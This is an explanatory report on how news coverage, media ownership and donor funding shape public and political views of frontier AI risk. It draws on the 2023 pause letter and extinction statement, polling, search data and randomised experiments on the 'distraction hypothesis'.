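# How media coverage, media ownership and funding shape public views of frontier AI risk

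## How public statements about AI risk reach voters and lawmakers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Some researchers, executives and politicians say these models carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or something comparable. Others think the danger is remote, or suspect that talk of it serves somebody's interests. Most voters and lawmakers cannot settle the technical argument for themselves. They learn about it from newspapers, television, podcasts, social platforms and online creators, and people with a stake in AI policy own or fund many of these sources. Some of that money comes from AI companies and their investors, and some from donors who worry about what the companies are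 building.

### From a statement to a law

For a warning or a reassurance to change policy by way of public opinion, five things have to happen in turn.

1. Statement: someone makes a public claim about AI risk, in an open letter, an interview, a film or an advertisement.
2. Coverage: outlets pick the claim up and choose how to present it.
3. Exposure: people come across the coverage and pay it some attention.
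4. Opinion: their beliefs change, or the salience of the issue does, meaning how much it matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote.
5. Policy: legislators or regulators act differently as a result.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A record of payments proves that somebody tried to influence opinion, but opinion may not have changed. Voters' beliefs about AI may also have little effect on how they vote. Someone may think that AI could kill everyone and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, in which case a legislator has little reason to care what that voter thinks about AI.

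Scientists and lobbyists can also influence senators in private conversations, without going through the press or voters. A bill may therefore pass or fail after a media campaign for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

### What coverage does to a claim

Agenda-setting is the effect of media coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they believe about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first empirical study of it in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the content of the news media those voters used. Because the two matched, they concluded that the public had adopted the press's priorities. A match in one town during one campaign cannot rule out that editors were following their readers.

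For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms each article reported and sort them into seven categories. Of the US articles they analysed, 37.3% reported social, economic or environmental harms, such as growing inequality. Only 20.0% reported failures and limitations of AI systems, the category that includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The study did not measure whether readers ranked their own worries in the same order, and its sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden after the release of ChatGPT, describes agenda-setting research on AI as limited so far.

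A writer frames a story by presenting its subject so that one aspect, such as danger or progress, stands out. Allaham and colleagues give examples from US coverage of AI system failures, in which right-leaning outlets wrote about machines that might annihilate humankind or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote that ChatGPT had no moral compass and only crude guardrails that anyone could break. The criticisms that AI is too powerful and that it is poorly made suggest different laws. However, the researchers selected these examples and did not count how often each framing appeared, and outlets rated "right" supplied only 5.8% of the US articles.

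An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other trusted figure that people use to form an opinion without studying the issue. When President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, a Republican who had never read the order could still tell where the party's leader stood on regulation. Such cues can split opinion along party lines even when nobody has heard a new argument, so a researcher who looks only at the arguments being made will miss the cause.

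Journalists also rely on official and industry sources, who are easy to reach and hold the information. *An industry-led debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined British AI coverage (cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, 2024). This reliance is strong with frontier models, because the company that built an unreleased model may be the only body that has tested it. The company's account then becomes the main evidence in the story, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Reporters can and do look beyond these sources. Allaham and colleagues point to investigations of the COMPAS algorithm, which American courts used to predict reoffending, and of the Dutch child benefit scandal. But those systems had already harmed people whom reporters could find and interview, which isn't possible with a catastrophe that has not happened.

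### Four ways money enters

Ownership of an outlet or a platform gives the most control. The *United States* chapter of the Reuters Institute's 2026 news survey describes a recent example. Paramount Skydance, whose head is the son of the software billionaire Larry Ellison, took over CBS, bought Bari Weiss's opinion site The Free Press for a reported $150 million and made Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. A joint venture led by Larry Ellison's company Oracle now runs TikTok in the United States. The people who control these companies could decide what CBS and TikTok carry about AI, though it isn't yet clear what they will choose.

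An owner may promise an editorial firewall, a rule that those who fund or own an outlet may not direct what it publishes. An owner may instead want to go direct, speaking to the public through its own media rather than through independent journalists. OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN raised that possibility. Americans are suspicious of media owners in general. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), US respondents rated owners the most influential of six groups that might influence the news, including politicians and advertisers, though these ratings measure suspicion rather than what owners do.

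A donor can instead pay for reporters, through a grant or fellowship, at an outlet that keeps editorial control. This probably influences which topics the outlet covers. A newsroom with a funded AI reporter will probably publish more about AI even if the donor never sees a draft, so a donor who chooses which beat to fund also helps choose what the public hears about. More outlets could now seek such money. Membership of the Institute for Nonprofit News, a US hub for independent newsrooms, rose from 150 outlets to more than 500 in a decade, according to the Reuters Institute.

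Advertising and paid posts reach the public without going through a newsroom. The sponsor writes or approves the message and pays for it to be shown. Creators on YouTube and TikTok depend on advertising revenue, sponsorships and paid promotions, so political sponsors are another source of income for them. The Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* cites a 2024 study in which 77% of the news influencers sampled had no past or present tie to a news organisation, so most of them have no news employer's rules on whose money they may take.

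The hardest route to see is the funding of experts whom journalists quote. A grant to a university centre or think tank, or a salary at a company's own laboratory, gives experts time to write papers, testify and speak to reporters. The money rarely buys their opinions outright, since they may have held them for years. But if an article names an expert's university and omits the funder, readers cannot take the funder's interests into account. This applies equally to scientists employed by AI companies and to those whose institutes depend on grants from donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

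### Where people meet the news

How many people see what this money pays for depends on where they get their news. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) gives the latest American figures, from a Pew survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026.

| Source of news | Often or sometimes, 2025 | Often or sometimes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 63% | 70% |
| News websites or apps | 65% | 66% |
| Television | 64% | 63% |
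| Social media | 53% | 59% |
| Email newsletters | 30% | 34% |
| Podcasts | 32% | 32% |
| AI chatbots | 9% | 15% |

Across 48 markets, the Reuters Institute found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news, at 54%, ahead of television at 52% and news organisations' own websites and apps at 51%. News podcasts reached only 11%. Pew's podcast figure is higher, at 32%, partly because the two surveys cover different countries and partly because Pew counts people who get news from podcasts even "sometimes"; 10% of its sample do so often. Many podcasts are now filmed, so the figures for online video probably include some of their audience.

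Many people get news from influencers, but few rely on them alone. In August 2025, 21% of US adults and 38% of those under 30 regularly got news from influencers, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew defined influencers for its respondents as people with a large social media following who often post about news or about political or social issues. The Reuters Institute found that 27% of respondents worldwide had got news in the past week from creators who focus on news, and 46% from creators of any kind. Only 3% said that news creators met all their news needs. An influencer's paid post therefore usually reaches someone who also hears about AI elsewhere.

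Much of this exposure is accidental. In a Pew survey of December 2025, reported in *More Americans getting news by chance rather than seeking it out* (2026), 49% of US adults said they mostly come across news by chance, up from 39% in 2019. Among people who regularly get news from influencers, the share was 69%. People who scroll past a clip about superintelligence count towards its audience, though they may soon forget it.

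Audience size can also understate a platform's influence. Facebook is a regular source of news for 40% of US adults and X for just 10% (Atske, 2026, *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*), but the Reuters Institute considers X highly influential in politics and the media. A post on X that few voters see can still reach reporters and the aides who draft bills.

People who see a statement about AI risk in the news don't necessarily believe it. A quarter of Americans, and 15% of those on the political right, say they trust the news most of the time, so a large part of any audience starts out doubtful.

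### What each kind of evidence can show

Four methods turn up again and again in arguments about media influence, and each supports a narrower claim than its users tend to make.

A poll shows how many people give a certain answer to a question at one moment, but not why they give it. The wording also matters, because "Are you worried about AI?" and "Which issue will decide your vote?" measure different things.

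If concern about AI rises between surveys taken before and after a film's release, the film may be the cause, but so may anything else that happened in those weeks. Researchers can judge the film's effect more reliably if they also track similar people whom the film did not reach.

In a randomised experiment, people are randomly assigned to see a message or not, so any difference between the groups, apart from luck, is the effect of the message. Researchers in Zurich tested AI-risk headlines this way. The method's weakness is its artificial setting. Participants read what the researcher gives them, with no competing posts to scroll to, and usually answer questions minutes later.

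Allaham and colleagues used content analysis, which counts what outlets published. This method provides good evidence about coverage but none about public opinion. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) notes, in its review of earlier research, that public attitudes to a new technology can mirror the stance of the news media. Even a close match would not show that coverage shaped opinion, because editors might be writing what their readers already believe.

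There is plenty of evidence on how people feel about AI in hospitals, but far less on what makes them fear an AI catastrophe. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% on survey experiments and 3.2% on analysis of news media. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI at the centre of most extinction warnings. These methods also don't cover how public statements affect policy, which has to be traced through draft bills, votes and the reasons legislators gave at the time.

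### Why a large audience can mean a small shift

A message's direct effect can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of people it reaches by the average change in their opinion and by the share of that change that lasts. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a video about AI catastrophe gets 40 million views in a country of 250 million adults. Excluding repeat views, children, foreigners and people who left after a few seconds, it reached 10 million adults. Suppose also that an experiment finds that watching the video raises the share of people who call AI a serious danger by 4 percentage points, for example from 50% to 54%. Three months later, only 1 percentage point of that increase remains.

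10,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 100,000 people

That is a lot of people, but only 0.04% of the adult population. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, roughly 75 times larger, so it could not detect the change. At the same rates, every adult in the country would have to watch the video to move national opinion by one percentage point.

The estimate could be too high or too low. People who choose to watch a film about AI doom are often already worried, so they have less room to become more worried than participants in an experiment. But viewers also talk to friends, newspapers write about popular videos, and someone who hears the same warning every week for a year may respond differently from someone who hears it once. An average can also hide growing division in the country. If half the audience becomes more worried and the other half becomes irritated and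 less worried by the same amount, the net change is zero.

The effect on legislators also depends on who the 100,000 are. They might influence legislators if they are concentrated in a few closely fought districts and angry enough to vote on the issue, but they will have little effect if they are spread evenly across the country. A podcast with 5,000 listeners, 50 of whom help write legislation, could influence a bill more than the video did without shifting any national poll.

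## The two open letters of 2023 and their news coverage

In the spring of 2023 two American nonprofits published open letters about AI risk, and reporters around the world covered both. Editors already wanted stories about AI after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute cited machine-made propaganda and lost jobs as well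 as the loss of control over civilisation.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign it.

Journalists had the letter under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, and people added false names before the institute was ready to check them. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, confirmed to Pirate Wires that the signatures of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Altman runs OpenAI, so for a time he appeared to be asking his own company to stop. The false names also included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according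 to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*, which relayed the Guardian's reporting. LeCun then publicly opposed the letter.

It was unclear how many people had actually signed. On 31 March, Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000 the same day. Unchecked names may explain the gap, since Fortune (2023) had reported a day earlier that vetting was still going on. The institute's website now shows 31,810.

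The newsletter listed the Financial Times, Wired and The New York Times among the outlets that had covered the letter. Fortune's article shows how coverage could mix a warning about future systems with the news of the week. It moved from fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a puffer jacket to Altman's remark that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us".

News outlets reported criticism of the letter soon after it appeared. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, dated 31 March, quoted objections from researchers whose work the institute had cited. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant and that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. Her complaint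 resembles the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

Reuters put Elon Musk in the headline, although he was one of many signatories and, according to Tegmark, had no part in drafting the letter. Readers who knew Musk mainly as a businessman with rivals in AI had an easy reason to distrust all the signatories.

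### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its statement on 30 May. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It contains no proposal for a pause or any law.

In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report by Roose (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that the statement was kept to one sentence to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He thought a menu of 30 interventions would dilute the message. The center first showed the statement to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached the major AI labs, where some employees signed it.

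More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of release. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop work. No leader at Meta signed the extinction statement.

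Reporters focused on executives warning about a technology they were racing to build, and some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing. In *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, Zahn (2023) wrote for ABC News of a "sobering alarm" over the threat of mass extinction. Roose gave more space to doubts, noting that some sceptics considered the technology too immature to pose such a threat and that researchers sometimes did not explain how the disaster would happen.

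Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. This effect on the signatories didn't depend on persuading the public. After 30 May, a politician who brought up extinction risk could cite the heads of three leading AI companies.

### Who funded the two organisations

Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme in AI safety, soon after its founding. Reuters initially called his foundation the institute's primary donor and later corrected this to "a major donor". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a much larger gift in 2021. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, the institute's revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021.

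The Future of Life Institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says it helps guarantee its independence. Buterin has since distanced himself from the institute. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that he had expected the institute to convert no more than $10–25 million of his donated tokens into cash, and that he objects to its shift towards cultural and political advocacy on AI. He also denied that the donation endorsed all of the institute's positions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He therefore probably does not direct its campaigns, but an organisation with an endowment can keep campaigning after its donor changes his mind.

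The institute has received smaller sums from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and counts AI among its main causes. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, these sums equal less than half a percent of the institute's 2021 revenue.

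The Center for AI Safety depended more on the movement. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million in 2022, the year before the statement.

### How much AI news was about catastrophe

Before ChatGPT, companies prompted most AI stories. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study of British coverage examined 760 articles from six outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

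The extinction statement changed what executives said to reporters, but not how prominent they were in the coverage. Roose and Zahn both named Altman and Hassabis near the top of their reports, ahead of any academic. Two articles are too few to generalize from, and the large studies published in 2025 classify the harms articles report rather than the people they quote.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) extended their content analysis to 27 countries. Using much the same method over the same period, they collected 42,853 English-language articles from national outlets. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one negative effect of AI.

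Societal risks, such as job losses and election deception, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risks, which included extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%. That is about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

These shares are approximate. The researchers checked GPT-4o against 1,060 effects they had labelled themselves and found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They also counted information about building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, so the share for catastrophic risk in the wider sense is somewhat higher. The shares are also averages over 34 months, and in the week of the extinction statement the share was surely well above 7%.

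Coverage of existential risk varied only modestly with an outlet's political leaning. It appeared in 9.1% of articles from outlets rated right-biased and 6.8% of articles from those rated left-biased. Regions differed by about as much, with Europe and the Middle East highest at around 9% and Africa lowest.

Right-leaning US outlets gave far more space to political bias in AI than to human extinction. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that 43.1% of articles from right-biased US outlets covered misuse by malicious actors, often meaning a government that would make AI "woke" or suppress conservative speech. In left-biased outlets, the misuse stories were about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of the right-biased outlets' articles and 24.9% of the left-biased ones'.

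In an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Readers of such headlines would have learned that AI was dangerous, but mostly because of cheating, fraud, bias or unemployment rather than extinction.

### The network behind the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book about the press's turn against big technology companies, thinks reporters left out an essential part of the story. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces the warnings to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationality. The rationality movement grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. She names Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest donors, and says they are responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted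 to existential risk from AI. She wants reporters to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

Weiss-Blatt does not count how often articles omitted this background, but Roose's report supports her claim. It describes the Center for AI Safety as "a nonprofit organization" and the Future of Life Institute as "another A.I.-focused nonprofit". It does not mention donors or effective altruism, though it does identify LeCun, who had not signed, as the head of Meta's AI research. Reuters did name a funder of the pause letter's publisher, the Musk Foundation, but that foundation is not part of the network Weiss-Blatt describes.

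Her argument is weaker as an explanation of why people signed. Among the signatories of the extinction statement, Hinton had worked on neural networks and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning for decades before effective altruism existed, and Martin Hellman had helped to invent modern cryptography in the 1970s. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and professors at Chinese universities also signed it. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed the pause letter. Donors paid for the organisations that gathered these names, but there is no sign that they paid these people for their opinions.

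Other signatories are weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt's argument. Russell leads a research centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy has funded. She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has reason to exaggerate his forum's importance, but if he is even half right, the executives' signatures did not independently confirm the movement's beliefs.

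Newspapers also had their own reason to print warnings. Weiss-Blatt reports that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on best cases, and that an essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Editors who watched those readership figures would have run more warnings even if no donor had been interested in AI.

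### Polls and searches

Many Americans were worried about AI before either letter appeared. In a Monmouth University poll of January 2023, 55% said they were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's press release, 61% said that AI threatened humanity's future. That poll took place in mid-May, two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have influenced the result, but the pause letter might have.

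The best before-and-after comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked US adults the same question in December 2022 and August 2023. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52%. The letters may have contributed to this large increase, but in those months millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, and news about cheating and job losses multiplied. Pew's question was about daily life, so it cannot show whether more people had come to fear extinction.

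There is also little sign that the letters led people to look for more information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined online searches from the period of the letters to the autumn of 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both letters and the British government's AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Meanwhile, concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60% in various polls.

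The search data may miss some public interest in 2023. Providers of such data commonly scale a series against its own highest point. If that was done here, a surge in 2025 would make a smaller rise in 2023 hard to see. People who read about extinction on the front page may also see no need to search for it. Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the question because several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. They use the paper to argue for messages about jobs and children instead. Still, if the letters had created lasting public demand for regulation, some of it should have shown up in two years of searches.

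### Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit

No leading lab announced a pause in the six months after March 2023, and no government imposed one. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed developments since the letter, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

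Public discussion of AI had begun before the letters. In February 2023 Roose published an unsettling exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the company's technology chief later called one of the most-read stories in the history of The New York Times. The European Commission had proposed the AI law in April 2021. The week the pause letter came out, the institute's newsletter reported that companies were already lobbying to keep general-purpose systems out of the law.

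Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in early May, and Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The extinction statement came after both events, so it could not have prompted them. The pause letter came before them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed it, testified beside Altman, and the senators asked about the six-month pause it proposed. Altman answered that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but that the letter framed the problem wrongly. In July, Bengio and Russell testified to the same subcommittee. The senators might well have held the hearings without the letter, given how quickly ChatGPT had spread.

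The institute gives a more direct example from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The institute says UNESCO used the letter to urge member states to move faster on its principles for AI ethics. The agency had adopted those non-binding principles in 2021.

Britain's response came closest to addressing the risk raised in the extinction statement. On 7 June, eight days after the statement's release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models.

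The timing makes it plausible that the statement had an influence. Inviting governments to discuss catastrophe would have been harder if the heads of the leading companies had still been keeping their fears private. But Sunak had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and the official summary of their conversation listed existential threats among the risks they discussed.

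## Experiments on what risk headlines and articles do to readers

The 2023 polls could not separate the effect of the open letters from that of ChatGPT, because most people came across both in the same months. Randomised experiments avoid that problem. Academics and campaigners have tested headlines, mock articles, television clips and written arguments about AI risk on more than 15,000 people, though some of these tests had no comparison group and are experiments only in a loose sense.

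### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis, that talk of hypothetical AI harms draws attention away from existing ones, had supporters both among critics of the AI companies and inside one of them. In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote, in a passage that the academic paper *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that autumn that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also worried that speculative predictions would crowd out nearer problems.

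The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's other dangers assumes that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If extinction gets more attention, something else must get less, but that could be a subject unrelated to AI. Someone alarmed by one danger of AI may also become readier to believe in the others, in which case talk of extinction would help the campaign against biased software. During 2023, people on both sides made claims about whether this distraction occurs, mostly without checking them.

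### Headlines about extinction, bias and benefits

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

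Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

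In the first experiment, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The researchers then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions, with the capability question asked on both the 5-point and 10-point scales.

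The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, raising the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. On the ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, but the evidence for it was weaker.

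The increase on the ten-point scale was weaker because it did not hold up once Hoes and Gilardi accounted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Researchers usually accept a result if its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large when there is really none, is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would pass the threshold by luck alone, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values. The two increases on the five-point scale still pass easily, but the one on the ten-point scale has an adjusted p-value of 0.25.

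Among people who read about extinction, ratings of present harms on the capability question rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though only the first increase remained statistically significant after the adjustment. Under the distraction hypothesis, these ratings should have fallen.

The results on the separate questions were less clear. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. This is the best evidence for distraction in the data, though the paper's title does not reflect it. The same people rated present harms 0.36 points more likely to happen, but this result was not significant after adjustment.

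Hoes and Gilardi did not reproduce the fall in their larger third experiment, where the extinction headlines changed the rated impact of present harms by +0.11 points. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among those participants is very unlikely. Chance may explain the different results, but so may differences between the experiments. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all participants in that experiment rated only one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi's summary, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate than their paper's title.

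In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because anyone who pictured the end of humanity would presumably rate its impact far above that of biased software. Perhaps participants marked every harm near the same point on the scale, or did not picture extinction.

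Neither Hoes nor Gilardi seems to have set out to help people who warn of extinction. Hoes announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post that welcomes the finding, treats that reference as a sign that any bias was against them. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or".

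### Grants, searches and lawmakers' time

An observational test from late 2023 used records of what people and institutions had done. Its author, who worked in AI governance, disclosed being closer to the camp worried about extinction than to the one worried about present harms. If the distraction hypothesis held, organisations and critics concerned with present harms should have lost money or attention after the spring of 2023.

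Critics focused on AI's present harms did not obviously lose funding or attention during the wave of extinction coverage. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the extinction coverage as before it. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the money may reflect decisions made before the open letters on AI risk.

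The results for Google searches were mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. For most of the other topics, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which the author conceded was probably false.

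President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most advanced models. The British summit at Bletchley Park is better evidence that concern about extinction distracts governments from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the other covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organisers replied that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

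Neither test measures lawmakers' time, the scarcest resource in the argument. An executive order can be as long as its drafters like, but a legislature has a fixed number of hearing days, a small expert staff and few chances to vote. A committee that spends the spring on a bill about frontier models may not get to facial recognition before the session ends. Members of Congress did introduce bills on deepfakes and workers' rights in the second half of 2023, but introducing a bill takes almost none of the chamber's time. Testing this version of the hypothesis would require comparing committee calendars and staff assignments from before and after 2023.

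Hoes and Gilardi's experiment also left out competition for newspaper space. It compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but an editor who runs an extinction story may drop one about biased hiring software. Extinction stories probably didn't displace many others, since Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in only about 7% of the articles that reported harms from AI. Participants could also rate every danger as high, whereas a senator setting priorities has to choose between them.

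### Articles about everyday risks and benefits

In May 2024 another research team tested the effect of full articles in a survey of 3,165 American adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Some read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". Others read a 405-word negative article on the same topics. For instance, the positive article promised personalised lessons, while the negative one warned that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a brief definition of AI.

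The negative article lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while the positive one raised it by 0.24. Participants' expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life fell by 0.80 points after the negative article and rose by 0.40 after the positive one. The negative article's effects were thus two to three times as large as those of the positive article, which was the same length.

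The negative article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive article did not reduce it. This suggests that a company could use positive stories to make people like AI more without reducing their support for regulation. In an experiment about AI's environmental effects, however, positive messages lowered support for regulation. Messages about a single policy area may work differently from general articles.

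These numbers warrant some care. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, a test that nobody in the control group could fail, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group. The published text also gives the same two figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for AI development and for the question of whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

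The negative article was mostly about mistakes, surveillance, unfeeling robots and other everyday worries, so its effect is weak evidence of how readers respond to warnings of extinction. An older experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), came closer to that subject. Some participants read a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when fewer people had any experience of AI to weigh against what they read.

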